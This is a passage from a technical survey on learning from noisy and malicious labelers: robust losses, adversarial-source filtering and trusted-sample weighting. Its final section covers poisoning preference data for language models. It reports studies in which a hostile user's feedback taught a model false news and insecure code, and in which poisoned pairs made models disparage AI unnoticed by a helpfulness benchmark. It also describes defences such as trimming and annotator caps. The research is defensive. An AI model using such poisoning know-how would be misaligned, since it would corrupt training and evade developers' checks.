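In the third row, which is the most relevant, 10% of the labels were wrong, but the plain SVM's test error was still only 0.5%, so the ramp loss had little room to improve accuracy. It did reduce the number of support vectors by more than four fifths, giving the smaller classifier that Collobert and colleagues wanted. Robust losses may therefore improve accuracy little when the noise is random and the SVM is flexible and well tuned.

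Xu and colleagues found larger differences on small, difficult data. They trained on 100 recordings at a time to tell pairs of speech sounds apart, and tested on 5,000. Both versions of their method were significantly better than a plain SVM on six of the ten pairs and not significantly different on the other four. Two older robust SVMs did worse than the plain one on nine of the ten. With so few training examples, a few unusual recordings can move the boundary a long way.

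Recent work considers neural networks and more than two classes. With $K$ classes, a loss is symmetric if its values for all $K$ possible labels add up to a constant. When wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes, the factor $1-2\rho$ becomes $1-\rho K/(K-1)$, which for ten classes stays positive until 90% of the labels are wrong. Lemire Paquin and colleagues show that subtracting a loss's average over all the labels makes any loss symmetric. Doing this to cross-entropy, the standard loss for neural networks, gives a multi-class version of the unhinged loss.

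In practice, robust losses tend to be harder to train with. Lemire Paquin and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which cross-entropy eventually fitted the wrong labels, while the mean absolute error, a symmetric loss, resisted them but trained slowly and often underfitted. Many newer losses are compromises between these two. The two losses they propose instead lie between the unhinged loss and the mean absolute error. They tested these against seven existing losses on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, with both symmetric noise and noise that confuses similar classes. They describe the results as competitive with the best earlier losses, so the newer designs seem to be refinements rather than large improvements.

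None of these comparisons includes the teacher-dependent margin SVM or any other method that uses the teacher's identity. The two from 2006 predate that SVM, and the standard image benchmarks flip labels without assigning them to teachers, so a source-aware method would have no identities to use. A symmetric loss could easily be compared with the influence cap by adding the ramp loss with $s=-1$ as a baseline to the RCV1 experiment.

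## What do source identities and a small trusted sample make possible?

Source identities matter most when an adversary can choose examples as well as label them. If the learner merges all the data, such an adversary can keep the learner's error above the optimum, however much data there is. If the learner knows which source supplied each example, its error can approach the optimum, provided that most sources are honest and each supplies enough examples. If the learner also has a small trusted sample, most sources need not be honest.

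### The limit for merged data

Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993) stud

ies a learner that requests one example at a time. With probability $\eta$, an adversary replaces the example with any instance and label of its choice. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the true classifier, the distribution and the learner's internal state. One source of error they consider is an occasionally faulty teacher.

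Their limit on the share of bad examples, stated earlier, also means that no learner can guarantee an error below $\eta/(1-\eta)$. Suppose $\eta$ is 10% and the adversary attacks a rare instance that makes up one ninth of the clean data, or 10% of all the data. That instance then gets as many wrong labels as correct ones, so the data look the same whichever label is correct. Any label the learner chooses is wrong in one of the two cases, with an error of one ninth, or 11.1%.

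A classifier that flips a coin on this instance is wrong half the time in either case, so its overall error is 5.6%. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves that a learner that randomises its answers can achieve half the old error limit in general, which settles a question from 1999. The table gives the lowest error a learner can guarantee with unlimited data when the adversary corrupts 10% of the examples and some available classifier would be perfect on clean data.

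| The adversary changes | Who picks the examples he changes | Fixed answers | Randomised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| instances and labels | chance | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| instances and labels | the adversary | 20% | 15% |
| labels only | the adversary | 20% | 10% |
| labels only | chance | 0% | 0% |

Evil teachers who receive a random share of the examples belong in the last row. An adversary who chooses which labels to flip can flip half the labels of an instance that makes up 20% of the data. Assigning examples to teachers at random prevents this.

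The step from 11.1% to 20% follows a general pattern. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, 2026) show how to convert an efficient learner with error $e$ under randomly placed corruption into one with error of about $e(1-\eta)+\eta$ when the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt. When $e=\eta/(1-\eta)$, the new error is about $2\eta$. The conversion needs a learner that works for every distribution of instances. They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that for a learner designed for one known distribution, the rates of corruption an efficient algorithm can tolerate in the two cases may differ by an arbitrarily large factor.

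Learning close to the limit also takes a lot of data. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, if the noise rate is $\Delta$ below the highest tolerable rate, a learner needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon/\Delta^2 + d/\Delta$ examples, where $\varepsilon$ is the target error and $d$ measures how flexible the available classifiers are (for linear ones, roughly the number of features). For a target error of 5%, the highest tolerable noise rate is 4.8%. Moving from one percentage point below that rate to a tenth of a point below it raises $\varepsilon/\Delta^2$ from 500 to 50,000.

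### Comparing the sources with one another

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, prove that the limit disappears if the learner uses the sources' identities and the adversary controls fewer than half of the sources. Each of $k$ sources supplies $n$ examples, all drawn independently from the same distribution $D$. An adversary who knows all the data, $D$ and the learning algorithm then changes the instances and labels however he likes in a share $q$ of the sources. The guarantee holds whether the corrupted sources are fixed in advance or the adversary picks them after seeing the data, though it is somewhat weaker in the second case.

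The method rests on the discrepancy between two data sets, the largest gap between the error rates that any available classifier $h$ has on them:

$$\text{disc}(i,j)=\max_h\big|\,\text{err}_i(h)-\text{err}_j(h)\,\big|.$$

The learner trusts a source if its discrepancy from at least half of the other sources is below a threshold, and trains on the data from all trusted sources. Honest sources form a majority and differ from one another only by chance, so they pass. A corrupted source can pass only if it is close to at least one honest source, in which case no classifier performs much better or worse on its data than on honest data.

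In the example with the rare instance, suppose nine sources are honest and the tenth contains only the rare instance with the wrong label. The correct classifier has an error rate of 0% on each honest source and 100% on the tenth, so the learner rejects the tenth. With a threshold of 0.2, the adversary could corrupt about 20% of his examples, or 2% of the whole data set, without being rejected. With 100 times as many examples per source, chance differences are a tenth as large, so the learner can use a threshold of 0.02 and limit him to corrupting about 0.2% of the data set.

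For common sets of classifiers and a fixed group of corrupted sources, the extra error shrinks like

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1-q)\,k\,n}}+\frac{q}{\sqrt n},$$

apart from constants and logarithms. The learner doesn't need to know $q$. One clean source on its own would give $1/\sqrt n$, and the table shows the sum as a multiple of that:

| Corrupted share, $q$ | 10 sources | 100 sources | 10,000 sources |
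|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 40% | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

By this measure, an honest party gains from pooling data even when 40% of the other sources are hostile. Adding more sources soon stops helping, however, because the term $q/\sqrt n$ doesn't depend on $k$. The extra error goes to zero as $n$ grows, which Dekel and Shamir's second theorem doesn't guarantee.

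The constants in Konstantinov and colleagues' explicit bound are large. For 100 teachers, ten of them evil, with 1,100 labels each, the bound at 95% confidence allows an error 14 percentage points above the optimum, even before adding its terms for the flexibility of the classifiers. With 25 labels each, it allows 95 points, which is too loose to be useful. They also ignore computing time, although finding the classifier with the largest gap can be intractable.

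The first of two lower bounds shows that the learner needs to know which source each example came from. If the learner merges the sources, then for some distribution on which a perfect classifier exists, the adversary can push the error above $q/(8(1-q))$ with probability over 5%. This holds for any amount of data and any training procedure. For $q=20\%$, the bound is 3.1%. Merging discards the one fact that exposes the adversary, which is that all his examples came from a few sources.

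The other bound holds even for learners that use the identities. However many sources there are, the adversary can push the error above $q/(8n)$ with probability over 5%, so adding sources can't make up for having few examples from each. With $q=20\%$, this threshold is 1.25% for sources with two examples each and 0.025% for sources with 100.

### When the adversary can only label

Neither lower bound applies to the evil teachers of the 2009 papers if examples go to teachers at random and some available classifier is perfect on clean data. The learner can then minimise disagreements on the merged data, even if each teacher gives only one label. The theorem about merging is therefore no reason to reject methods that ignore which teacher gave each label when an employer collects the labels by handing out tasks at random.

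Identities become valuable again when the correct label is itself uncertain. Suppose honest teachers call a certain kind of example $+1$ only 60% of the time, and evil teachers with 20% of the labels always call it $-1$. The merged data then contain $0.8\times0.6$, or 48%, positive labels, so the learner predicts $-1$, and its error on these examples is 60% instead of 40%. More data doesn't help. But if every teacher has labelled many such examples, the honest ones cluster around 60% positive and the evil ones are at zero, which is easy to see. (Flipping every label would have done less damage here, because 56% of the merged labels would still be positive.)

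### Measuring sources against a trusted sample

A learner with a small sample known to be clean can compare each source with that sample instead of with the other sources. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2019) does this without limiting the number of corrupted sources, but it assumes a weaker adversary. The adversary can choose the distribution behind a source but not the individual examples, which are drawn from it at random.

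The method estimates a source's discrepancy from the trusted sample by flipping all of the source's labels and training a classifier on both data sets together, giving each the same total weight. Flipping the labels turns an error rate of $e$ into $1-e$, so if the best classifier has an average error of $\bar e$ on the combined data, the discrepancy is $1-2\bar e$. An honest source's flipped labels contradict the trusted ones, so no classifier has an average error much below 50%, and the discrepancy is close to 0. If an evil teacher reversed every label, flipping restores the correct labels, so $\bar e$ is close to 0 and the discrepancy is close to 1. In practice, the method replaces the search for the best classifier with a convex problem that gives an approximate answer.

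The learner then gives each source $i$, with $n_i$ labels and discrepancy $\text{disc}_i$, a weight $\omega_i\ge0$. The weights add up to 1 and minimise

$$\sum_i\omega_i\,\text{disc}_i+\lambda\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{\omega_i^2}{n_i}} .$$

(This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the SVM's regularisation weight.) The first term favours sources that resemble the trusted sample. The square root is smallest when every label counts equally, so it penalises weightings that waste data.

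Suppose three sources have 100 labels each and discrepancies of 0, 0 and 0.5, where 0.5 is what a teacher who guesses at random would have in a very large sample. If the third source has weight $x$, the other two have $(1-x)/2$ each, and the objective is

$$0.5\,x+\frac{\lambda}{10}\sqrt{\frac{(1-x)^2}{2}+x^2}.$$

At $x=0$, raising $x$ slightly adds 0.5 per unit through the first term and saves $\lambda/(10\sqrt2)$ through the second. The third source therefore gets no weight until $\lambda$ exceeds $5\sqrt2$, or about 7.1. At $\lambda=10$, setting the derivative to zero gives $7.5x^2-5x+0.5=0$, whose smaller root is 0.12. (The larger root came in when squaring and isn't a minimum.)

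| $\lambda$ | Weight of third source | Equivalent number of equally weighted labels | Wrong labels by weight, if the third teacher guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 200 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 250 | 6% |
| 20 | 0.24 | 288 | 12% |
| 100 | 0.31 | 299 | 16% |

For a loss between 0 and 1 and 95% confidence, the error bound of Konstantinov and Lampert corresponds to $\lambda\approx4.4$, which drops the guesser completely. In their experiments, they instead choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation on the trusted sample.

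Discrepancies of exactly zero are unrealistic with 100 labels, because some classifier will always fit one honest sample better than another by luck. But because the weights add up to 1, adding the same amount to every discrepancy doesn't change them. Luck therefore does harm only when it affects some honest sources more than others.

Honest specialists are a bigger problem. In the earlier example, three teachers label only finance articles and a fourth labels only nature articles, and each gives 80 correct labels. A trusted sample with the same mix is one quarter nature articles. A classifier that is wrong about nature and right about finance has an error of 25% on the trusted sample and 100% on the specialist's articles, so the specialist's discrepancy is 0.75, and the others' is 0.25. If the trusted sample is used only for comparison, the specialist gets no weight for any $\lambda$ below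 about 7.7, leaving no nature articles to train on. Including the trusted sample in the training data, as the experiments do, helps if it contains enough nature articles. The 2020 filter would reject this specialist, because the discrepancy between a nature source and a finance source is 1.

### What the experiments found

The first test used Amazon reviews of 957 products, with 25 numbers summarising each review. The task was to tell positive reviews of one product from negative ones, using 100 trusted reviews of that product and 100 reviews of each of the others. Nobody had corrupted any labels, so the test concerned the relevance of the other reviews, not their honesty. The average error was 28.9% with discrepancy weighting, 30.1% with the trusted reviews alone and 31.2% with all reviews weighted equally. The 1.2-percentage-point improvement over the trusted reviews alone is larger than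 the statistical uncertainty, but small for 95,600 extra reviews.

The second test used 37,322 photographs of animals and added corrupted sources. For each of 85 attributes, such as whether the animal is black, Konstantinov and Lampert used one group of 500 photographs as the trusted sample and 59 other groups of 500 as the sources. They corrupted some of the sources in one of six ways: setting all labels to the same class, shuffling the labels, shuffling the features, blurring the images, blacking or whiting out 30% of the pixels, or swapping two colour channels. They ran each of the 510 combinations of attribute and corruption 100 times. The table shows in how many combinations their method was clearly better, meaning that the difference in average error exceeded the two standard deviations combined.

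| Compared with | 10 of 59 sources corrupted | 30 of 59 | 50 of 59 | all 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted sample alone | 505 | 487 | 442 | 0 |
| All data, equal weights | 115 | 370 | 468 | 484 |
| Median of one model per source | 47 | 336 | 504 | 499 |
| Robust loss on all data | 308 | 416 | 455 | 485 |

The method was never clearly worse than any of these four. With ten corrupted sources, using all the data usually worked about as well. The method's advantage over taking a median grew sharply once most sources were corrupted, because a median, unlike a trusted sample, depends on the majority being right. When every source was corrupted, the method performed as well as the trusted sample alone, which is the best one could hope for.

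The comparison with a robust loss is weak evidence about the losses in the previous section, because it used a modified logistic loss and Konstantinov and Lampert suspect that training got stuck in poor local minima. No source behaved like an intelligent opponent, either. Only two of the six corruptions changed the labels, and both damaged a source so badly that a comparison with 500 trusted photographs would easily reveal it. A teacher who mislabels a few well-chosen examples would have a small discrepancy and keep most of their weight.

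### Limiting the corrupted pull without identities

A learner with neither source identities nor trusted labels can still avoid the Kearns–Li limit if the data have enough structure. The adversary in the Kearns–Li argument needs a rare, isolated instance on which he can outnumber the correct labels, and no such instance exists if every clean instance has many clean neighbours with similar margins.

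Early results of this kind were weak. *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Klivans, Long and Servedio, 2009) gave efficient algorithms for linear classifiers on several kinds of well-spread data, but the share of corrupted examples they could tolerate fell roughly with the square or the cube of the target error. Halving the target error therefore meant reducing that share to about a quarter or less. Shen's reweighted hinge loss removed this dependence, although the margin it requires grows with the logarithm of one over the target error.

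Shen starts from Talwar's argument that the pulls of all labels on $w$ must cancel at the solution. An adversary who chooses the instances can point them all in the same direction. If a share $\xi$ of the $m$ examples is corrupted and instances have length about 1, the combined pull of the corrupted examples can reach $\xi m$. The pull of the clean examples towards the right answer is only about $\gamma m$, where $\gamma$ is the margin of the clean data, so the plain hinge loss can tolerate a corrupted share at most on the order of $\gamma$.

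Such an alignment shows up as an unusually large variance in that direction. After removing very long instances, the learner therefore looks for a weight $v_i$ between 0 and 1 for each example, such that the weights add up to at least $(1-\xi)m$ and

$$\frac1m\sum_i v_i\,\langle u,x_i\rangle^2\ \le\ \bar\sigma^2\qquad\text{for every direction } u \text{ of length 1}.$$

Here $\bar\sigma$ is about as large as the clean data would need, of the order of $1/\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions. Suitable weights exist with high probability, because giving every clean example 1 and every corrupted one 0 satisfies both conditions. The learner can't identify that solution, but it can find *some* solution in polynomial time, and any solution will do. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

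$$\sum_{i\ \text{corrupted}}v_i\,|\langle u,x_i\rangle|\ \le\ \sqrt{\sum_{i\ \text{corrupted}}v_i}\;\sqrt{\sum_i v_i\langle u,x_i\rangle^2}\ \le\ \sqrt{\xi}\;\bar\sigma\,m .$$

With 10,000 dimensions, $\gamma$ and $\bar\sigma$ both around 0.01, and 1% of examples corrupted, the corrupted pull can be $0.01m$ without weights, which is as strong as the clean pull. The weights limit it to $0.001m$. The learner then minimises the hinge loss with each example's loss multiplied by its weight.

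The search for weights does not use the labels, so the weights do not protect against evil teachers who flip labels on randomly assigned instances, which are all genuine. The hinge loss itself protects against those flips under Talwar's conditions.

The guarantee is also far from practical use. It covers mixtures of at most 64 well-spread groups and, like the later theorem about flipped labels, allows a corrupted share of at most $1/2^{32}$. With 10,000 dimensions, a target error of 5% and 95% confidence, it requires more than 100 trillion examples. Shen made little effort to improve the constants, but says this approach can't raise the tolerable share to near one half.

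*Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* (Li, 2026), a single-author preprint, explains why. Suppose $\eta$ is 1%, and 2% of the examples are genuine and lie in two small clusters, ten standard deviations either side of the centre. The adversary puts his 1% in the same two places. His examples add $0.01\times10^2=1$ unit of variance, no more than ordinary clean data have, but their pull, averaged over the data set, is $0.01\times10=0.1$, ten times that of the same number of typical examples. A program that uses only variances can't distinguish his examples from the genuine ones beside them, and Li shows that on average at least a third of the pull survives. The factor $\sqrt\xi$ therefore reflects a real weakness of variance-based weights, not just a loose step in the proof.

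Using higher powers than the square makes distant clusters stand out more. With the power $2t$, the bound on the pull is proportional to $t\,\eta^{1-1/(2t)}$, and the running time grows exponentially with $t$. At $\eta=1\%$ this expression is 0.100 for squares, 0.063 for fourth powers and 0.065 for sixth powers, so the gain is modest and ends at fourth powers. In the example with two clusters, the genuine examples raise the fourth moment twice as much as the corrupted ones, so a program that uses this moment would have to discount both. The tolerable share also stays below a quarter of the fraction of clean data that is sure to lie near any given instance. In Shen's analysis of 64 groups that fraction is 1/256, so the tolerable share stays below about 0.1%.

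These barriers apply only to methods that choose weights once, from a limited set of moments. Li leaves open whether a procedure that alternates between filtering and training could avoid them. Knowing which teacher supplied each example would avoid this particular problem, because a teacher whose examples all lie ten standard deviations from the centre clearly differs from one with a random sample.

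### What each method has to be given

| Method | Identities | Trusted labels | Assumption about clean data | The adversary may control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence cap | yes | none | random deal to teachers | labels from a minority of the data |
| Multi-source filter (2020) | yes | none | same distribution at every honest source, many examples each | everything in under half the sources |
| Discrepancy weighting (2019) | yes | 100 to 500 in the tests | trusted sample resembles future examples | the distributions of any number of sources |
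| Reweighted hinge loss | no | none | wide margin, well-spread groups | everything in one example in four billion |

An employer who already has a few hundred checked labels can use discrepancy weighting at little extra cost, and it is the only one of the four methods that still works if most of the hired teachers are bad. For an employer without checked labels, the influence cap needs weaker assumptions about the data than the reweighted hinge loss and is easier to compute than the multi-source filter.

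A trusted sample would help the search engine from the 2009 paper less. It could get trusted labels by paying people to judge a sample of results, but most accounts click too rarely to be compared reliably with those labels. With thousands of word features, some classifier will agree with nearly all the trusted labels and still contradict both clicks of a two-click account. Honest and evil accounts of that size therefore all have discrepancies close to 1 and get similar weights.

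## Does the idea carry over to preference labels for language models?

The influence cap needs only a small change to work on preference labels. The data are a bigger obstacle. They often don't record who gave each label, and two people can prefer different answers without either being wrong.

### A reward model is a classifier of pairs

Developers often train a language model (a program that writes text) on people's judgements of its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an annotator sees a prompt with two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns from these choices to give each answer a numerical reward $r$. The developer then trains the language model to write answers with high rewards.

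Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, set out the usual way to train a reward model. Let $y=+1$ if the annotator prefers A and $-1$ if they prefer B, and let $\Delta=r(A)-r(B)$. The Bradley–Terry model says that annotators prefer A with probability $\sigma(\Delta)=1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. Training minimises the logistic loss, which averaged over $m$ labels is

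$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\log\left(1+e^{-y_i\Delta_i}\right).$$

Learning a reward model from preference labels is a classification problem in which each instance is a pair of answers, the margin is $y\Delta$, and the annotators are the teachers. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the reward model is a linear classifier of the difference between the two answers' features. Kusaka and colleagues study an attacker who can set labels but can't change the answers, and an evil teacher has the same powers. If a company assigns comparisons to annotators at random, the assumption that instances are assigned to teachers at random also holds.

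A label's influence on the reward model depends on its residual, $1-\sigma(y\Delta)$, which is the probability the model gives to the answer the annotator rejected. Residuals lie between 0 and 1, as do the SVM's dual variables when multiplied by $m$.

### The cap for any convex loss

Let $\ell(z)$ be a convex, differentiable loss that never increases with the margin $z$. Give each teacher a price $\nu_t\ge0$, as in the derivation for the hinge loss, and subtract a shift $s_t$ from the margins of that teacher's labels:

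$$\min_{w,\ \nu\ge0}\ \frac\lambda2\|w\|^2+\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\ell\big(y_i\langle x_i,w\rangle-s_{t(i)}\big)+\sum_{t}\frac{\epsilon\,\nu_t}{\sqrt{|S_t|}},\qquad s_t=\sum_s\nu_s-\frac{m\,\nu_t}{|S_t|}.$$

With the hinge loss, this gives the required margin $1+s_t$ of Dekel and Shamir.

Write $a_i$ for the slope of the loss at label $i$'s shifted margin, with its sign reversed. A small rise in $\nu_t$ changes the objective at the rate

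$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m a_i-\frac1{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t}a_i+\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{|S_t|}}.$$

This rate can't be negative at the minimum, because otherwise a higher price would lower the objective further. So no teacher's average $a_i$ exceeds the overall average by more than the slack, which is the same influence cap as before.

The logistic loss on a label is $\log(1+e^{s_t-y_i\Delta_i})$, where $s_t$ is annotator $t$'s offset to the reward difference $\Delta_i$. A negative offset has the same effect as raising the reward of the answer they chose, so contradicting them adds less loss. The method caps each annotator's average residual, computed after the offset. This version is an untested derivation from the 2009 method, and no published reward model appears to use it.

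Suppose 80% of annotators always prefer A in a certain kind of comparison and 20% always prefer B. Each gives 100 labels, all on comparisons of this kind, with $\epsilon=1$ and no regularisation:

| | Plain reward model | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Reward difference, A minus B | 1.39 | 4.72 |
| Model's probability that A is preferred | 80% | 99% |
| Average residual, majority | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Average residual, minority | 0.80 | 0.17 |
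| Offset, majority | 0 | 1.58 |
| Offset, minority | 0 | −6.33 |

If the 20% are evil, the cap helps, because every good annotator prefers A. But it also inflates the reward gap $\Delta$ between A and B. In the standard theory, RLHF multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by $e^{\Delta/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how far the language model may move from its starting point. At $\tau=1$, the cap raises this factor from 4 to about 112, so a developer would have to retune $\tau$.

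How much of the theory carries over depends on the reward model. If its features are fixed and the objective includes regularisation, the problem is convex and Proposition 1 still holds, because its proof requires only weights between 0 and 1 and a solution that doesn't depend on which good teacher got which example. Theorem 2 would need a new proof, since it relies on reducing the evil labels' loss to exactly zero, and the logistic loss is always positive.

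In practice, developers often train the features too, as part of a deep network, which makes the problem non-convex. Any local minimum still satisfies the cap, because the argument above varies only the feature weights. However, training may settle in a poor minimum, and neither guarantee about good and evil teachers applies. A large network may also memorise its labels, in which case all residuals fall towards zero and the cap no longer has any effect.

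### What poisoned feedback has changed

The most striking results involve attackers who control more than labels. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated one hostile chatbot user who writes prompts and votes on the replies. This user supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples for Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and the rest were ordinary feedback. They trained the model with KTO, which learns from votes on single replies instead of comparisons between pairs.

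| What the user promoted | Chosen in multiple choice | Produced in open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about an invented animal | 51–65% | no lasting effect |
| False financial news | 81% | no lasting effect |
| Insecure program code | 53% | 60% |

Before training, the model chose the claims about the animal 5% of the time and the false news 34% of the time. The rate for the false news was higher because the model tended to guess. Scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed.

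Getting the model to state a falsehood unprompted took far more feedback. In a preliminary run where 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were hostile, it did so in 16% of answers. The attack was also much weaker with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The rates were 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to KTO's, which is hard to reconcile with KTO's rates of 51 to 65%.

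*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap between preferring an answer and writing it. In its experiment, 10% of the preference pairs taught a model to speak badly of AI whenever the subject came up. After DPO, the open models Pythia and Qwen both favoured the poisoned answer in about 99% of such pairs, but Pythia expressed the negative view in only 30% of its own replies and Qwen in 7%. Both models still improved on a helpfulness benchmark, so a developer who looked only at that score would not have noticed the poisoning.

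Diluting the hostile examples with ordinary feedback gave little protection in the false news test. With 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback doesn't cancel the hostile examples because it concerns other things.

If that's right, the influence cap would probably fail to limit this user even if the developer knew which votes were his. When nobody else votes on the subject, the model learns what he wants, his residuals fall, and he looks like a good teacher. Assigning examples at random would prevent this, but chatbot users, like the search-engine optimiser, choose their own subjects.

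There is less evidence on pure label flips. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) studied a hostile training platform that reverses preferences on pairs about hate speech. Reversing a quarter of those pairs lowered the accuracy of a reward model built on DistilBERT from 65.7% to 63.7%, and reversing all of them lowered it to 59.1%. With GPT-2 small, reversing all of them lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 63.4%. These drops are small, but the clean reward models were not far above the 50% chance level, and overall accuracy is a poor measure of an attack on one subject. Entezami and Naseh report that the attack steered language models towards bad behaviour on the targeted subject.

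Kusaka and colleagues show that a reward model with $n$ fixed features depends on the labels only through $n$ sums. When there are far more labels than features, many different sets of labels produce the same reward model, and an attacker can reach some of them with far fewer flips than others. The number of flips is therefore a poor measure of the damage. However, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove for a simple class of models that the minimum number of flips grows in proportion to how strongly the clean labels push the model away from the attacker's target. Both analyses assume an attacker who can flip any label in the data set, not just those assigned to him.

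### A robust form of direct preference optimisation

DPO uses the same logistic loss as a reward model, with

$$\Delta=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}-\log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the trained model writes an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before training, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The cap could therefore give annotators offsets here too.

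Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, take a different approach that ignores the annotators. They assume a log-linear model, which scores an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. Let $v$ be the difference between the features of the two answers. A label with a residual of 0.3 pulls the weights one way with strength $0.3\,\beta\|v\|$. The reversed label has a residual of 0.7, so it pulls the other way with strength $0.7\,\beta\|v\|$. Flipping the label therefore changes the total pull by exactly $\beta\|v\|$, whatever the model has learned so far.

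The developer can compute that number for every pair before training. Trim-K deletes the $K$ pairs with the largest values, where $K$ is an upper limit on how many labels the attacker could have flipped. Soft-Trim-K keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. Since $\|v\|$ is the same whichever answer won, an attacker who only flips labels can't affect which pairs Trim-K deletes.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 160,000 preference pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences data set, with 30% of the labels flipped. The table shows how far the resulting model's probabilities were from those of a model trained by DPO on clean labels, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (zero if the two agree). All three methods in the second row also include a regularisation term.

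| Attack | DPO | Trim-K | Soft-Trim-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips on the highest-impact pairs | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Flips chosen to reach a target model | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.123 |

The first row is close to a best case for Trim-K, because the attack flips the kind of pair that it deletes. Against the more purposeful attack, trimming reduced the divergence by only 9%. With fewer flips, the harm from discarding good data could outweigh the benefit.

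Trimming also depends on some pairs having much more impact than others. If all pairs have the same impact, an attacker who flips 30% of the labels corrupts 30% of the total impact. If the developer then deletes another 30% at random, the flipped labels could make up 43% of what remains. If $K$ is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it's too high, the method discards more good labels than necessary. The main tests used a simple model on top of fixed sentence features, so they don't show what trimming would do for a full language model.

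Trim-K and the influence cap have complementary weaknesses. The cap can miss a single label with a very large influence, such as the wrong label on a long instance described earlier. Trim-K is designed to find such labels, but it can't use the fact that one annotator contradicts everyone else on hundreds of ordinary pairs.

### Who gave the label?

Some newer methods do use annotators' identities. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each annotator's reliability and the underlying preferences together, following Dawid and Skene, but this requires several people to judge the same pair. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes checking whether annotators give the same answer later, or when the question is reworded or reordered, and giving less weight to those who are inconsistent.

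These methods need labels from several identifiable annotators, which public data sets often lack. The public release of HH-RLHF, a widely used collection from Anthropic, gives the chosen and rejected conversations but not the annotator. The Stanford data set derives its preferences from Reddit votes, so each label combines the votes of many anonymous people. In UltraFeedback the labels come from an AI model, and with only one teacher the cap has no effect, because that teacher's average is the overall average. Some other public collections attach an anonymous code to each annotator. A company that pays annotators per task presumably has these records too, so it could try the cap on its own data.

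### When disagreement isn't an error

In the example with 80% and 20%, suppose the 20% aren't evil but prefer short answers or stricter refusals. The labels are the same, so the cap still turns a four-to-one split of opinion into near unanimity. That was a success when the minority was evil, but here it erases a real preference.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference data typically have no true label, because annotators may legitimately want different things. According to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), annotators weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety and politeness, but the reward model is trained only on which answer they chose, not on their reasons.

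The 2009 definition of a good teacher doesn't fit this case. If the population prefers A to B four to one, such a teacher would pick A in 80% of these comparisons and B in the rest. Real people are more likely to give the same answer every time. Because these differences between people persist, Proposition 1 doesn't protect them, even if they're all honest.

The cap restrains an honest minority if the disputed question comes up often enough. Suppose everyone agrees on all other comparisons and the residuals there are close to zero. At $\epsilon=1$, a minority annotator with 100 labels hits the limit when more than 21% of their comparisons concern the disputed question. With 2,500 labels, 4% is enough. The annotators who contribute the most labels are therefore the most likely to lose influence because of a difference in taste.

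Consistency checks help with part of this, because they can separate careless answers from firmly held views. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* accordingly splits the variation in rewards into a part due to inconsistent answers and a part due to stable differences between people. But an evil annotator who reverses every label is also perfectly consistent. As with the honest specialist, test examples can distinguish him from an honest minority if they have an agreed answer, such as a pair of solutions to a sum where only one is right.

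A developer could go further and apply the cap only to comparisons of that kind, leaving questions of taste and values uncapped. This would miss an annotator who answers the sums correctly and lies only about values, because his labels look identical to sincere ones.
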